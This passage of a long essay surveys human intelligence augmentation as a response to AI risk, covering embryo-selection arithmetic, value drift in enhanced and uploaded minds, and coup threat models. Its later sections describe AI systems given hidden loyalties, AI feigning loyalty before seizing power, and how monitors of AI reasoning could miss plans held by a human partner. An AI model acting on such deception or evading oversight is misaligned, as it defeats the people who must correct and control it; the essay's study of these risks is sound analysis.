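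*a*/*c* > *A*/*C*.

In this example, alignment work would have to speed up more than twice as much as AI development. But if AI development is halted, alignment work only needs to finish before the halt ends.

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran MIRI, considered the same balance in 2013 and was mildly against speeding up augmentation. He thought its largest effect would be faster economic growth and scientific progress, and he leaned toward thinking that a slower world had a better chance of building safe AI. The conclusion saddened him, and he described being delighted by a piece of economic news before remembering that, by his own reasoning, it was bad.

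Muehlhauser considered several ways augmentation might favor safety. One was that alignment might be so hard that only a large team with IQs above 200 could solve it, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build a dangerous AI by trial and error. He doubted this, guessing that people in the lower range could solve alignment in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and nobody was racing them. If they failed, he thought it would probably be for lack of rationality or philosophical skill, and he was not convinced that either reliably improves with IQ above about 140.

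Safety researchers could gain an advantage by keeping augmentation to themselves, but Muehlhauser thought that would be very hard. He imagined one exception, a technique that gave its users a 10 percent chance of cancer, which perhaps only people devoted to making AI safe would accept. He also thought augmentation might make AI development depend more on understanding and less on raw computing power, which would favor safety, but he expected this effect to be too small to change the outcome.

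Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky disagree about how intelligent people must be to solve alignment, but both think the work needs a long time without competition. If Muehlhauser is right that ordinary researchers could eventually solve it, time is what they lack, and augmentation is useful mainly because it might reduce the time they need.

### Embryos, edited genes, drugs and implants

Embryo selection is the only genetic method already on the market. Doctors fertilize a couple's eggs outside the body, which is called in vitro fertilization (IVF), and a laboratory reads each embryo's DNA. Thousands of genetic variants have tiny effects on intelligence, so the company adds up these effects into a polygenic score, which the parents use to choose which embryo to implant. Because selection creates no new combinations of genes, the parents can only pick from the children they could have had anyway.

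Gene editing could go further by changing many variants at once. One participant in the LessWrong discussion, whose company works on this, says the main obstacle is turning an edited stem cell into an embryo. They say a researcher with a promising technique could not find $4 million to test it on primates. The participant also thinks scientists could be five to eight years from creating healthy "supergeniuses."

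The same participant calculates that the genetic variants already present in humanity could in principle produce someone with a predicted IQ of about 1,700, and notes that breeders have made chickens 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors. Other readers were skeptical, and the participant conceded that such a person might not be possible in any meaningful sense. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, the brain needs energy, and variants that help separately might do harm when combined. The calculation shows that people vary genetically in many ways, but scientists have measured the effects of those variants only in people with ordinary combinations.

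Drugs and implants could help adults who already have scientific training. A comment under *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that brain implants or signaling molecules might in theory work much sooner than genetic methods. But Yudkowsky pointed out in 2008 that caffeine and piracetam, a drug some people take to improve memory, will not make anyone much more intelligent than Einstein. Today's implants restore movement or speech but don't make people more intelligent.

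### What the best of ten embryos gains

Suppose a couple has ten healthy embryos and implants the one with the highest score for intelligence. Compared with a random choice, the child's expected gain is

1.54 × 10.6 × 0.3 ≈ 4.9 IQ points.

The 1.54 depends on how many options the couple has. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.

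The 10.6 reflects how much the couple's embryos can differ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population, but embryos with the same parents have about half the genetic variance of strangers. Standard deviation is the square root of variance, so the calculation divides 15 by the square root of two to get 10.6.

The 0.3 is the correlation between the score and intelligence, where 1 would mean perfect prediction and 0 would mean none. A correlation of 0.3 means that the score accounts for 9 percent (0.3 squared) of the differences in intelligence between people. This is close to what published scores achieve. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs for intelligence* cites up to 11 percent for cognitive abilities among unrelated people, which is a correlation of about 0.33. Part of that correlation comes from differences between families, such as ancestry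 or upbringing, which cannot help parents choose between their own embryos. If a fifth of the 0.3 came from such differences, the gain would fall to about 4 points.

More embryos would help surprisingly little.

| Embryos | Average lead of the highest score (standard deviations) | Expected gain (IQ points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 8.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 10.3 |

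As SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos* explains, scientists might one day make eggs or sperm from ordinary body cells, which would give couples many more embryos. But even a thousand embryos would add only about 10 points with this score. To get the 30 to 50 points TsviBT has in mind, scientists would need much better scores, gene editing, or a way to breed cells through several rounds of selection in the laboratory.

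Five IQ points would barely change one child's prospects, but if every child gained them, very high scores would become much more common. The number of people above 130 would roughly double, from about 23,000 per million to 48,000, while the number above 160 would nearly quadruple, from about 32 per million to 123. This matters for the comparison Muehlhauser considered, because if alignment needs much rarer ability than AI development does, augmentation would increase the number of people capable of alignment work by a larger factor. But it would also add about 25,000 people per million above 130, who might be able to work on AI, and only 91 above 160.

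### What the companies claim and what geneticists reply

In 2025, the embryo-screening company Herasight advertised larger gains than this calculation gives. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* reports that the company claimed a gain of 6 to 9 IQ points, with 6 from choosing among five embryos. To gain 6 points from five embryos, the score would need a correlation of almost 0.5 with intelligence. It would then explain more than twice the 11 percent of variation in intelligence explained by scores in published research. Correcting for the errors in short intelligence tests raises the estimated correlation, which could explain part of the gap.

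The post, whose author declares a conflict of interest, finds Herasight's claims plausible, partly because the company had been working with Alex Young, a geneticist whom all sides cite on how polygenic scores can mislead. His involvement is evidence of expertise but not an independent check. The companies also criticize one another. Herasight has accused Nucleus Genomics, which offers predictions of IQ and eye color, of being misleading and unreliable. Polygenic scores work best for people of European ancestry, because most of the available data comes from them.

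NPR's *These companies help parents try to pick their babies' traits* (2026) gives a price of up to $50,000 for the service, plus thousands more for IVF. Susan Klugman, a medical geneticist and former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told NPR that scores that predict traits were "not yet ready for prime time", especially for complicated traits like IQ. She also worries that parents who select for one trait might unknowingly select for a disease. The companies reply that they have carefully validated their scores.

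Other specialists agree that the method is not ready. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a 2026 review, lists several professional societies that have warned against using it in clinics. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening* examined scores for breast cancer, not IQ, and found that differences between a couple's embryos were usually modest. It adds that nobody has fully tested the scores in embryos. In *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, Ishii (2026) wants policymakers to consider banning the practice, with possible exceptions for serious diseases that appear late in life. According to Live Science (2026), Britain, Germany and France already ban it, although loopholes remain.

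Many genetic markers that each predict intelligence weakly can add up to a useful score. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* makes the common objection that intelligence has no definitive set of genetic markers, but a score doesn't need one. A better reason for doubt is that nobody has followed children selected for intelligence long enough to see whether the predictions came true. So far, researchers have tested the scores on adults and on pairs of siblings.

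The number of babies is also far too small to affect AI. NPR reports that the companies have helped create dozens, possibly hundreds. If 200 children of otherwise average ability each gained 5 points, the expected number with an IQ above 145 would be less than one. Parents who pay for screening may have higher IQs than average, but they could have had clever children without it.

### Two decades of childhood

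A child born the day OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, turned four in November 2026, the same month a mathematician at Anthropic announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. In 2021, the company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby whose parents had used polygenic selection, and that child is still of elementary-school age. A reader commenting on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimates that an augmented child would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher.

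Adding that to the time scientists need to develop each method gives a rough schedule.

| Method | When it might work | When the first researchers might be ready | Possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | Already on sale | 2047–2052 | About 5 IQ points |
| Gene editing or repeated selection | 2032–2037, with generous funding | 2052–2062 | 30–50 points, if supporters are right about the genetics |
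| The same methods, tried cautiously over two generations | After the first generation grows up safely | Mid-2070s | 20–30 points |
| Drugs or implants for adults | Unknown | Soon after they work | Unknown |

The estimates for editing and for caution come from an exchange under TsviBT's second essay. One participant thinks that $200 million to $1 billion could make strong methods technically possible within five to ten years. Another offers what they call a wild guess of about 50 years in total, because they expect scientists to wait until lightly modified children reach adulthood before trying anything bolder. The second schedule seems more realistic for any country that regulates medicine, because a mistake would affect a child who could not consent to the experiment.

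TsviBT answers the timing objection by arguing that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive. He gives substantial probability both to the next ten years and to a date many decades away, so work on augmentation could pay off in the slower cases. Suppose an extra billion dollars made augmented researchers available in 30 years instead of 40, dangerous AI had a 5 percent chance of arriving in the decade between, and the researchers would prevent a disaster in a fifth of those cases. The funding would then reduce the overall risk by one percentage point. That would be a large return, but the funding would not reduce the risk from AI that arrived sooner.

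Augmentation might also lower the risk before the children grow up. One participant in the LessWrong discussion hopes it would offer an alternative vision to AI, because a society that expected many human geniuses might feel less need to build an artificial one. But people would have to believe in the geniuses before seeing them, while AI companies can already show their customers results.

### What kind of pause would be long enough?

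A pause of a few months would be too short for an augmentation plan that takes thirty years. That is more than 120 times the 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei wants companies to wait before building on a breakthrough model. Yudkowsky and Soares say that augmentation is not a plan for surviving until 2028 or 2032, and that people who disagree about augmentation can still work together on a halt to AI development.

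Augmentation could shorten the necessary pause. Suppose ordinary researchers would need 100 years to solve alignment, which is within Muehlhauser's range, and augmented researchers arrived after 30 years and worked three times as fast. They would finish the remaining 70 years of work in about 23, so the pause could end after about 53 years instead of 100. If ordinary researchers would need only 50 years, augmentation would shorten the pause to about 37. If they would need 30 years or less, augmentation would arrive too late to help.

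A pause lasting decades would have its own dangers. One participant in the LessWrong discussion fears that more and more of the world could fall under governments like North Korea's, which modern surveillance might make impossible to overthrow. Another replies that the world has generally become more democratic over time, and that an AI obedient to its owners would be more likely to lead to dictatorship than a pause would. A 50-year pause would also have to survive wars, recessions and many changes of government, and one large country could end it by restarting its research.

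The pause would also have to cover more than data centers. Inspectors can find a building full of computer chips, but TsviBT's Blue researchers need only ordinary computers and conversation, and augmented people would be unusually good at such research. Yudkowsky and Soares want to ban AI research as well as restrict chips, because they think further breakthroughs might make it effectively impossible to stop people from building superintelligence. If a new method let someone build a dangerous AI with a few chips instead of a hundred thousand, inspectors would have to search homes and offices too.

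## Would people whose minds are greatly extended keep human values?

The modest augmentation that Yudkowsky and Soares favor would not let anyone match a superintelligence. Matching one would require much larger changes, which might also change what the person cares about. Large value drift would defeat the purpose of augmentation, because it would create a very powerful agent with goals that ordinary people do not share. The agent's human origin would not make it any easier to correct.

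### A head start over AI

In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers makes the hopeful argument that if people create minds more intelligent than any person by enhancing human brains or emulating them on computers, those minds would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from. The designers of a mind built from scratch would have to supply its values. If they program it directly, they may be able to write those values in. If they train it, as developers train today's AI, they control only the starting point, the learning method and the rewards, and have to hope for the right result.

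An enhanced person would start with human values, including many desires that people would reject on reflection. Chalmers points out that we at least understand these faults well, so his first maxim for handling superintelligence is to build the human-based kind first, if possible. He doubted that it would be possible, because other research might succeed sooner and stopping all of it seemed unrealistic. Sixteen years later, AI that does not copy a brain is far ahead.

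He also expects some values to change even if the technology works perfectly. A woman who values her own survival will probably care more about how emulations are treated once she becomes one. Her basic value would be the same, but it would lead her to take a different side in politics.

Sotala and Valpola's *Coalescing Minds* (2012) explains how the brain-like extension that Sotala and Yampolskiy mention might work, and calls it an exocortex. The proposal assumes that most of the cortex runs variations of one general method, which the device could copy. When experimenters rerouted signals from the eyes to the hearing area of young animals' brains, that area learned to represent what the animals saw. Adults can learn something similar when they receive images as patterns of touch on the tongue, which at first feel like a tickle and later begin to feel like seeing.

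An exocortex would take time to become part of the person. In the cortex, several interpretations of a signal compete, and support from neighboring areas helps one of them win. The brain and the exocortex would each have to learn from experience what the other's signals meant, which Sotala and Valpola expect to take months or even years. After that, either could tip the other toward the same interpretation. As the brain aged, its functions could gradually move to the exocortex until the person lived entirely in the device.

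Someone who moved into an exocortex might lose some of their own goals, though the device would not bring in another system's. Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that it could not replace the parts of the brain outside the cortex. Drives such as hunger and fear depend heavily on those parts, so the person might keep their memories and reasoning but lose some of what made them care about anything. The engineering is also a long way off. About 200 million nerve fibers connect the two halves of a brain, while one of the implants the paper describes had 96 electrodes.

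Sotala and Valpola think that people would not feel anything in particular when an exocortex did part of their thinking, because people cannot sense where in the brain their thoughts occur. The device would therefore be comfortable to live with, but users could not rely on a feeling of strangeness to notice that it was changing their priorities.

### When the upgrade changes the person

The British engineer Kevin Warwick had surgeons place an array of 100 electrodes in a nerve in his arm, which he used to operate a robotic hand across the internet and to exchange simple signals with his wife's nervous system. In *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003) and again in *Transhumanism* (2016), he considered how such connections might affect morality. He thinks a person wearing glasses, even glasses with a computer in them, still makes decisions as an ordinary human. But if part of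 the brain is a machine, the center of moral decision-making is "no longer of purely human form." He doubts that such people would defer to everyone else. "Why should augmented humans listen to what humans have to say?" he asked in The Irish Times' *Where man and machine will meet*.

Warwick is too quick to infer a person's values from what their brain is made of. A cochlear implant sends signals directly into the hearing nerve, and nobody expects its users to develop a new morality. Warwick reports no change in his own values either, though his implant was in his arm. A device that weighs options or generates desires would be more likely to change a person's values than one that supplies sound. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that even fairly small differences from an ordinary brain could conceivably produce "cyborg values," but they cite Warwick for this and offer no examples.

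Some Parkinson's patients became compulsive gamblers because a drug meant to help them move also changed what they wanted. An implant designed to improve memory or concentration could also affect motivation by accident, because the brain does not keep these functions fully separate.

People are good at resisting deliberate attempts to change their values. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that most members of cults eventually leave, and that large-scale social engineering meets resistance even under dictatorships. They conclude that the values a mind will accept depend on how it is built. This makes upgrades worrying even if people can resist propaganda, because an upgrade alters the mental structure that their resistance depends on.

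Joining two minds could also produce new values that no one could have predicted by examining the two people beforehand, or reveal that their existing values conflict. Sotala and Valpola imagine two people who merge because both want to promote communism. After studying it together, the pair discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist, and they may want to separate.

A change in values can be dangerous without making anyone cruel. Chalmers gives the example of a powerful system that values scientific progress but is neutral about human existence, and he would not expect humans to survive it in the long run. An enhanced scientist who kept her curiosity and lost only her attachment to other people might be pleasant to talk to for years before the difference mattered.

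### What competition would reward

Even if engineers learned to make upgrades that left values alone, people might choose upgrades that changed them. In a 2004 essay, which Sotala and Yampolskiy summarize, Bostrom imagined people handing over more and more of their mental skills to external modules that were not conscious. Some modules would make users more effective and also alter their values. People who accepted these modules could outcompete those who refused, even if the winners eventually stopped experiencing anything.

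For example, a module might make people better negotiators by dulling their sympathy for the other side. Most people would turn it down. The few who accepted it would win more contracts, hire more staff and have more money for the next upgrade, and their rivals would have to choose between accepting the module and going bankrupt. Sympathy could decline in this way even though nobody wanted it to.

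A population's values can also change without any individual's values changing, if some kinds of people become more common. A commenter in the discussion *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* thinks that roughly 1 percent of people have a personality that makes them betray others as soon as circumstances change. The commenter considers this already damaging and fears what would happen if the share were 90 percent.

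Selection changes values slowly among biological humans. A highly paid lawyer may have no children while someone on the minimum wage has three, and children often reject their parents' values. Uploading removes both obstacles, so it is the extreme case of selection among modified minds. An upload who earns enough can rent the computing power to run a copy, and the copy is an adult with the same skills and values. Sotala and Valpola calculate that if one worker were 0.1% better than the next best and willing to let employers make unlimited copies, every employer might choose that worker, whose copies could then outnumber the next best worker's by millions to one.

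Copying can change a population of uploads faster than people might expect, even if no engineer edits any of their minds. If only one upload in a million is happy to be copied without limit, and it and its copies double every month while nobody else copies, there will be 1,048,576 of them after 20 months, more than everyone else combined.

The economist Robin Hanson expects this process to favor uploads who do not mind being copied, or being deleted as long as another copy survives, and who have little interest in raising children in the traditional way. Shulman adds that copies willing to sacrifice themselves for the rest would be economically useful, so short-lived copies might come to make up most of the population. Bostrom worries that the capacity to enjoy humor, love, literature and parenting might gradually disappear. People have it because it once helped their ancestors, but it might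 bring no advantage in a world of uploads.

Uploads could change through direct modification as well as selection. Moravec predicted that they would have to become very unlike humans, because he thought the human mind, having evolved for a physical environment, would be outperformed on computers by a mind designed for them. Uploads could respond by rewriting themselves, far more precisely than any surgeon could alter a brain. They would therefore have the most freedom to change their values deliberately and also be under the strongest pressure to change them.

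Competition removes only the values that put an upload at a disadvantage, so an upload might keep a love of music if it listened after work. But if an advantage of a tenth of a percent decides who gets copied, even an hour of music is a serious disadvantage. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest that the dynamics might be less bad than they seem, and governments could limit copying or tax it to fund less competitive lives. Governments would have to act early, because after 20 months the fastest copiers in the example would have a majority.

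### Human values in unfamiliar conditions

Even perfectly preserved values might fail when the person who holds them becomes far more powerful. Machine-learning systems often go wrong in conditions unlike those they were trained on, as the coin-collecting agent did when researchers moved the coin. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes his suggestion that we think of a person as a badly designed AI that is confused about its own goals and has passed safety tests only in a very narrow range of situations.

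He might have in mind cases like voting. "One person, one vote" is a good rule when nobody can create an adult overnight. But an upload who sincerely believes in democracy could make a million copies of itself before an election, all of whom sincerely want to vote. Letting them vote would give one person a million votes, and refusing would deny the vote to a million people. The upload would be as committed to democracy as before, but that commitment would no longer be enough to decide whether the copies should vote.

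niplav worries about a related problem, in which a greatly enhanced person learns so much about reality that the things they cared about no longer seem to exist. A milder version happens when a religious man stops believing in the soul and has to work out what he had valued in other people all along. Most people recover from such a crisis, but they have friends, time and limited power while they do. niplav still considers superintelligent humans less dangerous than AI. An emulated human brain also seems to niplav much more trustworthy in unfamiliar conditions than an AI that has only learned to imitate human behavior.

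Joe Carlsmith takes this doubt further in his 2024 essay *An even deeper atheism*. He starts from Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile. For example, a powerful AI with every human value except a dislike of boredom might fill the future with repetitions of one ideal experience. The general argument is that two sets of values can agree in everyday life but lead to completely different outcomes when someone pursues them to the limit. Carlsmith asks why this would not also apply to the values of two humans.

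Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care about reducing suffering. The two groups have similar brains and often similar friends, and today both might give to the same charity. But if they controlled the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. Thinking harder would not necessarily lead them to agree. On the view Carlsmith is examining, nothing in the world corrects people's values the way facts eventually correct false beliefs. As people resolve their own contradictions, they could end up with very different values.

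The argument leads to the absurd conclusion that nobody could trust even their own future self with power, since a person who reads a book or falls in love is never exactly the same again. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion and treats it as a reason to examine the premises. He thinks a great many humans would do much better with the universe than an AI with arbitrary goals. He is also wary of judging anyone by what they would do as sole ruler of the universe.

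His reservations suggest that small differences in values matter most when an augmented person can act alone and wants to push one aim as far as it will go. Neighbors with different values manage to live together because none of them can remake the whole street. Similarly, an augmented person who shared power with others and pursued many aims in moderation would not need values that matched everyone else's exactly.

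### Twenty upgrades

Small risks add up over a series of upgrades. Suppose each upgrade has a 0.98 probability of preserving a person's values, whatever happened in the others. The probability that all 20 do so is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

After 20 upgrades, the person therefore has about a one in three chance of ending up with different values, even though each upgrade looked safe. For a 95 percent chance of keeping the same values through all 20, each upgrade would need about a 99.7 percent chance of preserving them. Chalmers likewise argues that even if every generation of minds tries to pass on its values, an emergency might force one to build a successor before it has time to get the values right.

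The figure of 0.98 is invented, and the upgrades might not be independent. If all 20 used the same method, and that method either always preserved values or never did, the probability of keeping them through all 20 could be as high as 0.98. Later upgrades might also be riskier because they take the person further from any brain that doctors understand.

People have a head start in this calculation because they begin with the right values. An AI with only a 50 percent chance of receiving those values would have about a 33 percent chance of still holding them after 20 equally risky upgrades, half the person's chance. But engineers might be able to build an AI that keeps its goals more reliably than a brain does. If each of its upgrades were 99.9 percent safe, the AI would be more likely than the person to end up with the right values, as long as its chance of starting with them was above about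 68 percent.

A person would be much more likely to keep human values if an inspector examined them after each upgrade and reversed any upgrade that had changed their values.

| Who inspects each upgrade | Chance that values survive all 20 |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.67 |
| An independent inspector who catches half of the changes | 0.82 |
| An independent inspector who catches 90 percent | 0.96 |
| The upgraded person, who approves of every change | 0.67 |

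The last row is the same as the first because a person whose values have changed will judge the change by the new values. Some of the Parkinson's patients felt that the urge to gamble was their own, so asking them whether their values had changed would have revealed little. An inspector with the same upgrades as the person may have the same blind spot. An inspector who misses a change and then adopts it will also overlook later changes in the same direction.

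Inspectors also need to compare the person with the original version, before any upgrades. Suppose they can notice a 5 percent difference in values, but each upgrade shifts the person's values by 1 percent in the same direction. If they compare each version only with the one before, the person passes every time, even after 20 upgrades have moved their values by 20 percent. Comparing each version with the original would reveal the change by the fifth upgrade.

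Mental upgrades would be easier to undo in an uploaded mind than in living tissue. Engineers could keep the original, try an upgrade on a copy and return to the saved version if it went wrong. But the rejected copy may be conscious and may not want to be deleted. Chalmers says that switching off a whole simulated world of conscious AIs would be a form of genocide, and suggests slowing it down instead. Engineers could also slow down a rejected copy while they decided what to do with it. Chalmers also proposes giving early AI systems a strong aversion to creating successors, so that people could study each generation before allowing the next. An augmented person could agree to a similar delay before each new upgrade.

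An unmodified person has trustworthy values but may not be clever enough to check whether a greatly enhanced person has kept theirs. If an enhanced woman refused to fund a hospital, the inspector might be unable to tell whether she had become callous or had found a better way to save lives that the inspector could not follow. She could also mislead the inspector on purpose. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, originally meant for AI, in which each system checks one slightly more capable than itself, in a chain that begins with ordinary humans. People with different numbers of upgrades could form a similar chain. It would fail if anyone misjudged the person above them, and an enhanced inspector might already have undergone the changes they were checking for. Having inspectors at several levels examine the same person would help, as would giving those inspectors different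 kinds of upgrades so that they were less likely to make the same mistake.

### Growth or loss?

Human values have always changed. Hanson argues that older and younger generations have often been in conflict over values, and he compares this with a future conflict between humans and AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that a civilization of uploads might enjoy very different things from us without anything having gone wrong. On this view, it would be a mistake to freeze today's values, just as it would have been a mistake to freeze medieval ones.

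If value drift means a change that a mind would have rejected beforehand, it includes some changes that most people would call moral growth. A slaveholder who came to oppose slavery, for example, might have rejected that change with disgust a year earlier. Requiring his earlier approval is therefore too strict a test, and how he changed matters more. If he read the testimony of enslaved people and could no longer defend what he was doing, he responded to something true about the world and can explain his reasons to others. If a device had removed his interest in money and slavery had become pointless to him, he would have reached the same position without learning anything, and another adjustment could just as easily reverse it.

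Chalmers describes an old philosophical disagreement that affects how much this test can show. David Hume, like Bostrom, thought that reasoning well does not determine what a mind values. Immanuel Kant thought that reason favors some values over others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant was right and intelligence brings rationality with it, enhanced people might become better than us, and their values might look wrong to us only because we are less rational. If Hume was right, greater intelligence does not ensure better values. Chalmers leans toward Hume but is not certain. Since the question is unsettled, an inspector should not assume that an unfamiliar value is either corruption or progress.

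Ordinary generational change also has protections that a series of upgrades would lack. It takes decades, so parents and children have time to argue. More importantly, children start with much the same kind of brain as their parents had. However strange a society becomes, its children are still born able to love, get bored and feel pity, and they can turn against what their parents built. An upgraded mind that loses one of these capacities will pass the loss on to each of its copies, and perhaps none of them will notice. A safer program would keep unmodified people around, with enough influence to object, and would avoid removing any capacity that a later generation might need to change its mind.

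Hanson argues that people should care more about whether AI systems respect laws and property than about what those systems want. Retired people keep their savings even though younger people could take the money by force, and humans might live on their wealth in the same way among far more productive machines. The same argument could apply to augmented people with unfamiliar tastes. Chalmers objects that a system much more powerful than us, with sufficiently different values, would have little reason to obey our laws. Sotala and Yampolskiy add that such a system could respect every property right and still talk people into one bad trade after another until they had nothing left.

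## Could augmented people themselves take over?

A person can want to rule the world out of ordinary ambition or resentment, and augmentation could give such a person the means to act. Everyone else would then face a powerful agent they could not correct, even though no machine had turned against its makers.

Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025) show in *AI-enabled coups* that this danger is very similar to AI takeover. In an AI takeover, a misaligned superhuman AI seizes power for itself, whereas in a coup the AI seizes power for a small group that controls it. They consider the two risks comparable in importance but think far fewer people are working on preventing coups.

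### The first few

Probably only a few people would have a powerful form of augmentation at first, because new medical technology tends to be expensive and risky, and few surgeons initially know how to use it. If the augmentation worked, these people could also use their new abilities to improve it. If their capability doubled every six months and everyone else followed the same path two years behind, they would be 16 times as capable as their nearest rivals for as long as the lead lasted. Nobody knows how large a lead is enough to seize a country, but people who fear AI takeover worry about a lead of this kind.

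An attached AI could produce such a lead quickly, because its owner could switch to a better model overnight. Genetic enhancement would be slower, because the children would take two decades to grow up. Teachers, journalists and foreign governments would see them develop, and other countries could copy the method in the meantime. If enhanced people did come to dominate, it would happen gradually, more like the rise of an aristocracy than a coup.

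*Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* (Hughes, 2026) recounts the bioethicist Nick Agar's argument, in a 2010 book, that radically enhanced people would come to see their interests as separate from everyone else's and might form a hostile overclass. Agar thought even kind ones would threaten other people's autonomy, because nobody else could understand their reasons. Hughes, one of the four writers Agar's book criticized, thinks the argument is weak against gradual, democratic enhancement but strong against building alien machine minds.

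Hughes's reply works only if enhancement is gradual and democratic. If voters set the rules and everyone can get the same improvements at about the same time, an overclass has little chance to form. Merging with AI might be neither gradual nor democratic, since the AI could improve suddenly and would probably belong to the companies whose owners Hughes distrusts.

### A person who does the planning

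Carlsmith's argument about the risk of AI takeover concerns systems with three properties: they outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand what gaining power would allow them to do. A person could supply the planning and the understanding. For example, an intelligence agency might have an AI that excelled at hacking and manipulation but had no aims of its own. Its officers would choose which governments to infiltrate, when to act and when to hide, and the AI would do the hacking and manipulation. Humans likewise supplied all of the strategy behind Stuxnet, the malicious software that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

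This combination could become dangerous before any AI could plan a takeover alone. But human involvement would also give other people chances to stop it. Conspirators have to recruit one another, move money and send instructions, all of which can leave evidence, and one person can direct only so many systems at once. A close link to an AI might weaken these protections. The person would need fewer accomplices and could send instructions straight to the machine instead of through a chain of officials, so perhaps nobody else would see them.

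Soundar and alkjash, who label their post "paranoid speculation," argue that alignment and control measures designed for AI alone are insufficient for closely integrated human-AI pairs. They add that earlier writers mostly asked how such pairs could do good. The usual measures might fail in at least two ways. An aligned AI is no protection if its user wants a coup. A monitor that looks for dangerous plans in an AI's reasoning might find none if the plan existed only in the person's head and the AI received only ordinary requests, such as to map a power grid, compare security contractors or draft a speech.

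Soundar and alkjash also warn that pairs could keep improving during a pause in AI research, as more people adopted AI and interfaces got better. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, whose augmentation plan needs a pause lasting decades. The adoption point is more convincing, because people can take years to learn what a tool is good for. Better interfaces would add less if people can make only about ten bits of choices per second. But wider adoption would also strengthen a would-be ruler's opponents, so a pause might produce many capable pairs without putting any one far ahead.

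### Coups without accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), the full Forethought report by Davidson and his colleagues, starts from the fact that even dictators depend on other people. They need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of these people refuse, the dictator falls. The report describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove this protection.

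- **Loyalty to one person.** A government under military pressure might rush to buy robot soldiers, and the head of state might insist that they obey the commander-in-chief. If the developers trained the robots to follow both the law and the leader, without settling which comes first, the robots might obey an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could tell its AI workforce to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Those systems could pass it on to their successors until an army bought one.
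- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or hack into robots that the army already had.

A plotter would not need to control the whole army. Forethought notes that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. Afterward, the new ruler could replace even close allies with AI. Forethought wrote in April 2025 that this kind of takeover would depend on AI much more advanced than what existed then.

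None of these routes requires an implant, but merging with AI comes close to creating the first, because Musk's third layer of the mind would be an AI loyal to one person. That might be harmless if the person were a schoolteacher, but if they were a general who commands robot soldiers, it would be the arrangement that worries Forethought.

Raising intelligence without AI is much less dangerous in this respect. A brilliant general might plan a better coup and recruit for it more persuasively, but would still need officers willing to join, any of whom could report the plot.

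A human coup could also turn into an AI takeover. Forethought points out that a plotter might rely on AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal. If the coup succeeded and removed everyone else able to resist them, the systems could then seize power from the plotter. A ruler merged with AI would be especially exposed if the AI could influence the ruler's brain as well as the army.

### Implants that keep a dictator in power

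Augmentation could also help a ruler who never used it, if everyone else had to use it. In *A new x-risk factor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Rafferty (2020) argued that BCIs could make totalitarian rule permanent. A journal version (Rafferty, 2021) sets out the argument in two steps.

Read access to people's brains would expose dissent. Ordinary surveillance records what people do and say, so a careful party official can hide his doubts for years, but a good enough brain reader would detect them. Write access would also let a state prevent dissent. The state could cause pain whenever someone had a forbidden thought, or reduce people's ability to feel angry at the government. It could also make a captured rebel loyal and send him to find his friends. Violent crackdowns can reduce support for a regime and provoke more resistance, but a regime that could adjust its citizens' feelings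 would avoid this.

Rafferty thinks the long-term effect on the number of free countries would be worse than the effect on any one of them. Countries sometimes switch between democracy and dictatorship. If nuclear weapons protected a dictatorship from invasion and BCIs protected it from revolt, it might last forever, while democracies would still sometimes collapse.

Suppose a free country has a 0.5 percent chance each year of becoming a dictatorship, and a dictatorship has a 1 percent chance of becoming free. If *f* is the first rate and *r* is the second, the share of free countries settles at

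*r*/(*r* + *f*),

which is two-thirds. If BCIs reduce *r* to zero, a world that starts with only free countries has about 61 percent of them left after a century and 8 percent after five centuries. The dictatorships need not be completely immortal either. If *r* falls to 0.05 percent, the share of free countries eventually settles at about 9 percent.

The argument depends on technology that nobody has, since today's decoders need a cooperative user and today's stimulators cannot make someone loyal to a political party. Surgery would also be slow. At 1,000 operations a day, a government would need 27 years to implant 10 million people. But it could implant 10,000 senior officers and officials, the people best placed to organize a coup, in ten days. Rafferty expects the wider population to buy BCIs as consumer products, in which case a government could take over devices people already had.

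Someone would also have to run the system, and whoever controlled its software might control the generals. A regime that made its people this obedient would give others a reason to seize the system. A rival or a misaligned AI could do so, and would gain control of a whole population that could not object.

Rafferty considers several defenses but is not confident in any of them. Governments could ban non-medical BCIs, but they often suspend protections in a crisis. Companies could develop good read-only headsets to reduce demand for implants, though these might instead make people want something better. Hackers or electromagnetic pulses might disable the implants and free the people who have them, but a pulse strong enough to do that could also damage hospitals and medical implants.

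### More ability, same motives

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu worry about people who want to destroy rather than rule. In a 2008 paper, they argued that raising intelligence without improving people's motives would make a catastrophe more likely. They restated the case and answered its critics in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011).

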